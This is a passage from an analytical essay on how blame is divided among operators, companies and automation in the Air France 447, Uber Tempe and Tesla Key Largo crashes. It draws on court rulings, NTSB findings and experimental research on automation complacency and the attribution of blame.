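Airbus's first fault concerned the cockpit display. The court held that a general message explaining the origin of the failure, shown in the first seconds, would have allowed the crew to react properly. It thought Airbus should have added one after the first incidents in which all three probes were affected. The BEA had also listed the lack of a clear display among the factors behind the accident.

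The second was that Airbus had not introduced a procedure called Stall Recovery before the accident. The court relied on experts who said that the aircraft could still have been saved at 35,000 feet. This is harder to reconcile with the investigation, because the BEA thought it was already too late when the captain returned, and the aircraft was then falling through about 35,000 feet. A recovery procedure also helps only a crew that knows the aircraft is stalling, and this crew did not know. But rehearsing the new procedure might have helped pilots recognise a stall sooner, and the older procedure may have left the flying pilot with the wrong nose angle in mind.

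Third, Airbus underestimated how serious the failure was. Manufacturers grade failures by their likely consequences, and Airbus had kept the loss of speed readings in the category "major". The court held that this deprived the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) of grounds to order changes to procedures and training, and that the next category up, "hazardous", would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. The grade rested on the assumption that pilots would quickly diagnose and handle the failure. Hindsight can bias judgments of companies as well as operators, and Airbus had graded the failure when crews were surviving it. But there was evidence before the crash that those crews were not using the procedure that was supposed to make it safe. EASA had also studied the icing incidents and, according to the BEA, confirmed the severity grade and decided not to make new probes compulsory.

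The fourth was a failure to inform the airlines. The court found that Airbus had adequate means of warning them and that its silences and delays had held up decisions about training. The BEA's milder account found that Airbus, Air France and the regulators had exchanged much technical information about icing. They had concentrated on replacing the probes and thought the remaining risk was under control because pilots had a procedure to follow. Nobody noticed that crews did not use the procedure. The BEA attributed this to everyone involved, whereas the court could assign faults only to the two companies on trial.

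Air France's first fault was failing to train its crews for this situation, or training them in the wrong way. In its favour, the training met the legal requirements, and the airline's manual had 38 pages on the physics of flying at high altitude. But an internal review had found that some of its long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

Air France's other fault, the court found, was that it dealt badly with crews' reports of repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009 and had no effective way of passing the lessons on to other pilots. The airline had sent out a safety note, but the court considered it inadequate. The BEA similarly found that the information available to pilots had not led them to think of blocked probes as a risk of a flight.

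### Whether the pilots broke the causal chain

The court found, in almost the same words for each of the six faults, that the fault had contributed "indirectly, but certainly" to creating the situation that made the deaths possible. The word "indirectly" accounts for the pilots' actions, which came between the companies' faults and the crash. The court departed from the 2023 acquittal in finding that the contribution was certain.

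Airbus's lawyers argued that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident and had therefore broken the causal chain. Legal systems accept such arguments when a later act is independent enough of the original fault. Suppose a garage fits bad brakes to a car. If the driver deliberately steers into a river, the garage is not to blame for the drowning. But if the driver panics when the brake pedal goes soft and swerves into a tree, the panic does not excuse the garage, since bad brakes are dangerous partly because drivers panic.

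The court put Flight 447 in the second group. It wrote that the faults it had found ruled out the defence's argument from the start, and that the argument did not hold up against the evidence. Both companies had failed to prepare pilots for the loss of their speed readings, or to give them the information they needed when it happened. If a crew then reacts badly to that loss, the original fault causes harm through the crew's reaction, so it would be odd to treat the reaction as an unrelated event.

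This counters the claim that only the pilots caused the crash, but it does not by itself show that the companies' faults made a difference. A defender of the acquittal can point out that the investigators never learned why the flying pilot kept pulling up. He may have been surprised, wanted to climb out of the cloud or fixated on the roll. Without knowing why he did it, it is hard to be certain that a better message or another simulator session would have stopped him. Other Air France crews had lost their speed readings and survived.

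The survival of other crews is weaker evidence than it looks, because poor preparation could have been a necessary part of what happened on this flight even if most unprepared crews survive. The uncertainty about the pilot's reasons is a better objection. The court seems to have answered it by finding that the lack of training had certainly helped to create the situation in which the crew lost control, not that proper training would certainly have saved the aircraft. French judges have disagreed about whether this weaker link is enough for a manslaughter conviction.

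In *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the conviction, Airbus stressed that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the positions prosecutors had taken during the investigation and at the first trial. These contradictions show how close the case was, but they do not show which judges were right. Claims Journal reported that both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews how judges have applied the law and does not rehear the evidence. The convictions will not be final until it rules.

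### The ruling and the moral crumple zone

In 2019, seven years before the conviction, Elish used Flight 447 as one of her main examples of a moral crumple zone. She argued that the public blamed the pilots for a breakdown to which automation, cockpit design and training had all contributed. Airbus's later defence in court fits her concept well, because it would have left only the dead pilots at fault.

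The Court of Appeal went to the other extreme, holding Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted by AFP, which leaves no blame for the crew. This would be wrong as an account of causes, because the flying pilot's stick inputs made the aircraft stall, and the court implied as much by using the word "indirectly". It makes more sense as a judgement about blame, but it is still a strong one, given that the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and the monitoring pilot had told his colleague to descend.

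The case shows that a crumple zone can fail to protect the companies behind it. Elish wrote about public perception, so the verdict does not refute her argument, and any benefit to the pilots' reputations came almost seventeen years after the crash. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the decision as an essential step in recognising who was responsible, though a union has an interest in verdicts that clear pilots.

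Four months later, on 28 September 2026, the Paris criminal court also convicted Swiftair, a Spanish company, of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the same maximum fine of 225,000 euros. Swiftair had provided the aircraft and crew for Air Algérie Flight 5017, which crashed in northern Mali on 24 July 2014 while flying from Ouagadougou to Algiers, killing all 116 people on board. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports the court's finding that negligence in training the crew had "contributed with certainty" to the accident.

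Swiftair's lawyers had objected that the prosecution ignored the dismissal of the same case in Spain. Suzanne Aillot, vice-president of an association of victims' families, said after the verdict that the company had tried to shift the blame onto the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing. The judges accepted that the crew had not reacted as they should have, and held Swiftair, which had trained them, responsible.

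## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: a safety driver convicted, a company not charged

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. In the driver's seat was Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber to watch the road while the car drove itself and take over if it made a mistake.

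The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 were watching their instruments but misunderstood them. Vasquez is harder to excuse because she was looking down while her phone streamed a television show, and Uber banned its safety drivers from using phones. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly and had taken away some of what might have helped her do it. Vasquez was convicted of a crime, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

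### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from data and video that the car recorded. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour.

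| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as "other", an unknown object, and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | It reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
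| 2.6 | It changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It changed back to "other". She was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It changed to "bicycle" again, fully in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second delay began |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The delay ended. An alert sounded, and the software planned to slow the car gradually |
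| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer left |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The reclassifications mattered because the software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded those positions, so it never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

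The engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

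The Volvo came with its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

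Vasquez was on the loop, so the car would keep going unless she intervened. It did not warn her that its software was failing to classify something ahead, and its only alert sounded too late for her to act. She could have learned of the danger in time only by watching the road.

### How Uber shaped the job

When Vasquez began training in 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted on a laptop how the system behaved. That autumn, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both tasks to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

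The second person in the car had been a check on the first. Adam Caplinger, a safety driver in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) recounts that managers then showed him video of himself typing on his phone after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran, who had designed a poster warning colleagues not to touch their phones, was caught photographing a vapour trail. Uber fired both men. They told Wired they would not have taken the pictures with a colleague in the car.

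The work was also repetitive. Vasquez was driving an 11-mile loop that she had completed in self-driving mode more than 70 times, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Former employees told Wired that company leaders wanted them to "crush miles", because the industry treated distance driven as a sign of progress. On the night of the crash, the car prompted Vasquez to take over once in 39 minutes, for a few seconds.

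Uber had a camera pointed at each safety driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and fired nine. The company knew that its safety drivers used phones at the wheel but had little idea how often.

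Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. According to Wired, he complained that some of the car division's drivers seemed poorly trained and were damaging cars nearly every other day. He urged the company to put a second person back in each car and to shrink the fleet.

### What experiments show about watching a machine

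The psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on sustained attention in Britain in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force began to worry that radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular jumps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. In two-hour sessions, they missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour, the finding Bainbridge cited.

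Later experiments showed that a reliable machine makes the problem worse. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. They caught 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. People who only had to monitor the engines were very good at catching failures in both conditions. This suggests that people overlook a machine's failures mainly when something else needs their attention.

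A more recent study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), tested people in real cars. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking straight at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits to them, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

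Vasquez appears to have found something else to watch, which none of these people did. Google employees came closer to this in an informal trial in 2013, when the company let them commute in self-driving cars and told them to watch the road. Wired reports that they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept on the highway, and that Google ended the trial within weeks. The company decided that only full automation, with no human in the loop, would be safe. Marc Green's *Death By Uber 4* also cites research from 2017 in which people supervising an automated car spent more time on other activities as they came to trust it.

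The NTSB calls this loss of attention "automation complacency" and concludes that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. There is strong evidence that a safety driver's attention will drift, but weaker evidence that any particular driver will start a television show. Still, the experience at Google and the 18 cases at Uber show that using a phone at the wheel was a common form of inattention.

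### Whether an attentive driver would have stopped

The NTSB thought Vasquez's distraction affected the outcome. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, just as Herzberg was entering the next lane. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. The agency concluded that an attentive person would "likely" have avoided the crash or reduced its force, but it did not estimate what share of drivers would have managed this.

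According to Phoenix New Times, the police found that 85 per cent of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet away. They derived that distance from a test in which an officer drove the Volvo slowly towards a colleague in dark clothes and could see her from 637 feet. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2*, on Green's website, explains that detectives then reduced the distance to allow for ordinary drivers, who do not know that someone will be there. The share of motorists who would have recognised the danger and braked in time may be much smaller than 85 per cent.

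The police calculated that a driver who reacted at 143 feet could have stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed 'The Voice' just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Slowing down might have been enough. Phoenix New Times reports a police estimate that braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, and that she needed only 2.1 feet to get clear.

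Green, who has worked as an expert witness, disagrees. He applies the same reductions to 350 feet, Herzberg's distance from the car when the radar first detected her, and gets about 79 feet, or one and a quarter seconds, which would be too late for almost anyone. The reductions are rough multipliers, though, and the result ranges from ample time to almost none depending on the starting distance.

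Green concludes that "many or most" ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, although his own summary says only that "some" would have. He also claims that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome. His evidence does not support such a strong claim, because even late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact. In the test-track study, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed even though their eyes were on the obstacle, but most did not crash. If Vasquez had been looking at the road, Herzberg would probably have had a much better chance of surviving, though she might still have died.

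### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to watch the road and supervise the car, and it attributed this failure to her looking at her phone during the whole journey. It then listed contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk
- its ineffective oversight of safety drivers
- its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency
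- Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing

The agency attributed the three failings at Uber to an inadequate safety culture. At the time, the self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

Green finds this ranking contradictory. The agency accepted that people are bad at such monitoring and that Uber had put Vasquez in that position, yet it named her lapse as the cause and treated Uber's decisions as background. He suspects that investigators tend to blame whatever happened last, and notes that the probable-cause statement does not mention the software's failure to recognise Herzberg. But the agency criticised the software elsewhere in its findings, and it can consistently say that a lapse caused the crash and that other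 people made the lapse likely.

The ranking still matters, because many readers will remember only the first item. The NTSB says it does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised the company's role instead. Wired quoted him as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

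### The prosecution

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose attorney's office had previously worked with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, the office passed the case to Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019, the county attorney there, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in the letter, so it is unclear whether she thought the evidence was weak, the law did not cover such conduct, or Uber had done nothing wrong.

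Polk also recommended further work on the case against the safety driver. She thought the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what had happened, and asked for an expert to establish what the driver would or should have seen. With Uber out of the case, there was no longer a conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County.

In August 2020 a grand jury there indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. According to Wired, she faced four to eight years in prison. KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian* quotes the new county attorney, Allister Adel, calling distracted driving "an issue of great importance in our community". That description treats Vasquez as an ordinary driver. An ordinary driver who looks away for 26 seconds will usually leave the lane, and that risk is a strong reason to look back. Vasquez had looked away for that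 long earlier on the same trip, on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened.

Vasquez pleaded guilty on 28 July 2023 to a lesser offence, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation (ABC15). Endangerment concerns the risk that a person creates for others, so the court did not have to decide whether an attentive driver would have saved Herzberg.

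It also left the facts about the phone untested at trial. The streaming service Hulu told police that Vasquez's account had played *The Voice*, a talent show, from 9:16 until 9:59 that night, a minute after the crash. The NTSB found that while the car was moving she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the console, where she had put a phone. She told its investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this. Green reports that she gave a different explanation, that she was using the messaging app Slack for work. The camera did not capture the phone's screen, so the evidence that she was watching the show is strong but circumstantial.

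Uber paid compensation to Herzberg's family, settling with her husband and daughter within ten days and later with her parents and son. But no Arizona court examined the company's conduct, as the court in Paris did with Airbus and Air France, and no jury divided the fault between driver and company, as one later did in a case against Tesla.

### A broken rule and a predictable lapse

The case against Vasquez rests on choices she could control. Her three weeks of training at Uber had covered the phone rule and pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and she knew the car was experimental. Nobody can choose never to daydream, but she could have left her phone in her bag or taken a break, which managers allowed when safety drivers needed one. The show began before she reached the public road, so she had time to reconsider. Beltran, whom Uber had fired for his own photo, told Wired that what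 she did was far worse.

Her defenders argue that the job made inattention likely. Green calls it nonsense to think anybody could concentrate on the same monotonous road for 73 circuits. Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, disabled the automatic braking that might have compensated if she wasn't, and designed its software to rely on her in an emergency. A company that assigns hundreds of people to watch reliable cars for hours should expect some of them to stop watching. On this view, failing to provide a backup for their inattention is a design fault.

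Both arguments can be right. A lapse may be predictable across many drivers and many shifts, but whether Vasquez could have avoided hers depends on what she could do that night. Similarly, a city can predict that some people will speed on a wide, straight road beside a school. Each person who speeds is still at fault, and so is the city if it could have built speed bumps and did not.

Vasquez is less to blame because her lapse was predictable, but she is still partly to blame. Repeated uneventful trips had led her to believe that looking away was safe, and a person whose surroundings constantly encourage a mistake deserves less blame than one who makes it unprompted. But she wasn't forced to look away. She knew the rule and the reason for it, so she met the knowledge condition, and she had control at least until she started the show.

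The same predictability makes Uber more blameworthy, because the company knew that its staff broke the phone rule and had months to respond, while Vasquez had seconds. Its changes after the crash show what it could have done earlier. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when a driver looked away for several seconds.

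The amount of blame Uber deserves does not depend on how badly Vasquez behaved. If she had put her phone away and been daydreaming when Herzberg stepped into the road, she would have deserved far less blame, but Uber would have deserved just as much.

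## The Tesla crash in Key Largo, 2019: a jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in his Tesla with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

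As in Tempe, the person supposed to be supervising the car had stopped looking at the road. But McGee was a customer, not an employee, and this time a jury considered the company's conduct as well as the driver's. In August 2025 it assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, and awarded $243 million against the company.

### A car that detected the obstacle and kept going

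Autopilot on McGee's 2019 Model S combined two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control kept the car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer kept it in its lane. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Engineers class Autopilot as a Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the car.

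*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the undisputed facts. McGee was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with almost no lighting that ends in a T-junction a few miles from his home. The cruise control held the car to 45 miles per hour on roads like this. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, which overrode the cruise control but left some other parts of Autopilot running. The two sides disagreed about which parts, and about whether the emergency braking still worked.

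McGee was trying to book a flight by phone with American Airlines, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. While he felt around for the phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It gave him no warning and did not brake. Tesla later explained that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data to develop future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering.

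McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also said that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He only had to look up and brake, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 had to interpret misleading instruments and perform an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

### What McGee thought the car would do

McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving. He understood that it would not stop for stop signs or red lights, and that reacting to them was his job. But he also said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. He believed the Tesla would stop if there was a parked car in the way.

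These statements are consistent, because people can accept that a task is theirs and still expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Judge Bloom suggested that a juror might see McGee as a ship's captain who was responsible for the voyage but trusted his first mate to step in.

McGee's belief excuses him only in part. It may explain why he thought it was safe to look down, but not why he ignored a stop sign he knew the car would not obey. Tesla pointed out that he had driven this route dozens of times and had braked for the sign himself on every trip. His account of what he had expected also came after the crash, when he had a reason to shift some of the blame.

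Autopilot judged whether a driver was paying attention by measuring the turning force of their hands on the wheel. If the driver ignored several warnings, Autosteer switched itself off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". The car's records showed that McGee often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive, which the system counted as a new drive. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the night of the crash.

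### The case against Tesla

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had designed and sold Autopilot in a way that encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. One of their complaints was that McGee could use it on Card Sound Road at all. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

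They also argued that Tesla's driver monitoring was too weak. Tesla had records of McGee repeatedly misusing the system, but neither trained him nor seriously restricted his access. Alan Moore, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, proposed a one-week suspension after each strikeout. Uber had also known that its safety drivers used their phones, but its knowledge was incomplete, whereas Tesla's software had logged each of McGee's lapses.

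The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing made drivers too trusting. In a video, the company had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety". He compared a supervising driver to an elevator operator, saying nobody would want one in a modern elevator. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

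There was less evidence that the marketing had affected McGee. Nothing showed that he had seen the video or heard Musk's claims, though he thought he had watched other videos, including one of people driving a Tesla with their hands off the wheel. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused people. In a survey Tesla ran in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That is only 7 per cent, but it would be a lot of people across a whole fleet.

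Tesla had included clear warnings in the manual, but McGee had not read them. In Florida this would normally defeat a claim that the warnings were inadequate. Judge Bloom let the claim go to trial because the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and a jury might find that Tesla had made it too hard to use. She rejected a manufacturing defect claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from the design Tesla intended. She also rejected a claim of negligent misrepresentation because the victims had never relied on anything Tesla said.

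### Tesla's defence

Tesla (2025) set out its defence most fully after the trial, in a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, it said, his foot was on the accelerator, and his hands had been on the wheel for at least the last twenty seconds, so he was driving the car himself.

The company also argued that Florida law judges a product by the technology available when it was made. In 2019 emergency braking was designed to keep a car from hitting the back of another vehicle in its own lane, and the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. If cars had braked for everything outside their lane, they would have stopped for imaginary hazards and caused other crashes. Tesla said that no car in the world would have stopped for the Tahoe, and that the plaintiffs never named one that would.

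This answers the complaint about braking well, but the others less well. Tesla noted that of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac, restricted its system to approved roads. Only four used a camera to check where the driver was looking. But Tesla could have locked McGee out for longer after a strikeout without any new technology. The 45 mph limit also suggests that the car could already detect that it was not on a highway.

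The twenty seconds McGee had his hands on the wheel support both sides. They show that he was steering, or at least could have been, and that he met the monitoring system's requirements while looking at the floor.

The plaintiffs had more trouble proving that a better design would have prevented the crash. Moore conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe even in a car without Autopilot, as people do crash at that junction without it. He also could not be sure that a suspension would have been in force that day. But Florida law requires plaintiffs to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, and an injury can have several such causes. Judge Bloom thought jurors could reasonably find that both McGee and Tesla had contributed substantially.

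### How 33 per cent became $243 million

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party that contributed to an injury a percentage of the fault, and a defendant pays compensation in proportion to its share. The jury can also assign fault to people who are not on trial. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, but the jurors still had to decide his share.

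They valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed a third of this, or more exactly 33 per cent:

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and the jury's division of fault did not reduce them. Tesla's total was $242.57 million.

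The compensation followed from strict product liability, which does not require carelessness. To win punitive damages in Florida, plaintiffs must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant was guilty of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For a carmaker, this means a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot, and had put off fixing the problem so that it could keep collecting data from its cars.

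The jury thought McGee was twice as much at fault as Tesla, but it also thought Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish. The two findings are compatible. The jury did not explain its reasons, so nobody can say which defect or piece of evidence persuaded it.

The percentages are also imprecise. The jury had no formula for dividing the fault, and another jury might have assigned Tesla 10 or 50 per cent instead of 33. The first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and that jury found Tesla not to blame at all.

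Tesla's liability also depends on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most American states, an injured driver whom a jury found 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing. If McGee had been the victim and had sued in one of those states, Tesla would have owed him no compensation under the same division of fault.

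### The 2026 ruling and the appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (case number 26-10858).

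In July, business groups filed a brief in support of Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more. If makers of driver assistance are held liable for every reckless person who misuses it, they warn, companies will leave such features out and more people will die. This concern is serious if driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes. But the argument assumes that Autopilot worked purely as a safety feature, and the plaintiffs complained that it also made drivers less careful.

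The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, stresses the tension in basing punitive damages, which require extreme fault, on strict liability. It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. That court found evidence that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards.

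Even if the punitive award survives, it may be reduced. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to cancel the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the "net" compensation. The effect of that limit depends on whether "net" means Tesla's own share of the compensation or the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would bring the total down to $170 million. Three times the full amount is $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio, which would leave Tesla owing about $85 million.

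Tesla also objects to the evidence jurors heard about Musk, other crashes and its handling of the data from McGee's car. It says this evidence turned them against the company, and that the judge had found before the trial that Tesla did not withhold data in bad faith. But Electrek reports that in October 2025 she penalised Tesla for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate". Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it did not have the crash data, which an outside researcher then recovered.

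The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. In September it settled with the family of a driver who died when his Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported.

### How people divide blame in experiments

One jury's verdict is a poor guide to how people in general would judge such a crash, partly because the jurors heard weeks of evidence about one company. Researchers have tried to isolate how a machine's involvement affects judgments of blame by giving many people short invented cases and changing one detail at a time.

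Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues ran the best-known of these studies, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a person or a machine, shared control. The main driver was in charge, and the second could step in. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and only the second made a mistake, by taking over and hitting the pedestrian. In others, both made mistakes, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in.

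When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and suggested that governments should set safety standards instead of leaving them to the courts.

The Key Largo verdict partly fits the experiment, since both the driver and the car failed to respond and the jury gave the driver the larger share of the blame. But the jury was not lenient with Tesla, which it ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors were judging a company whose records and public claims they had seen, rather than a machine in a story a few sentences long. McGee was also speeding and looking for his phone, so he may have deserved the larger share.

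In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues tested whether people consider a driver's ability to prevent a crash when they assign blame. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. This is direct evidence for the complaint that people blame operators unfairly. It suggests that people can blame operators even when they know the operators' limits, so explaining those limits may not be enough to change their minds.

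Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021), however, found that people blamed a fully automated car more than a human driver who made the same mistake in the same situation, even in situations that they thought were harder for the car. This may differ from the 2020 study's result because the fully automated car had no human supervisor to blame. People seem to judge a machine harshly when it drives alone, but to shift blame to a human who was supposed to be supervising it.

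*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised paper for a 2026 conference, reports two experiments, with 780 participants in total, that examined the supervisor's role more directly. The scenario is set in a hospital rather than a car. An AI system wrongly classes a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

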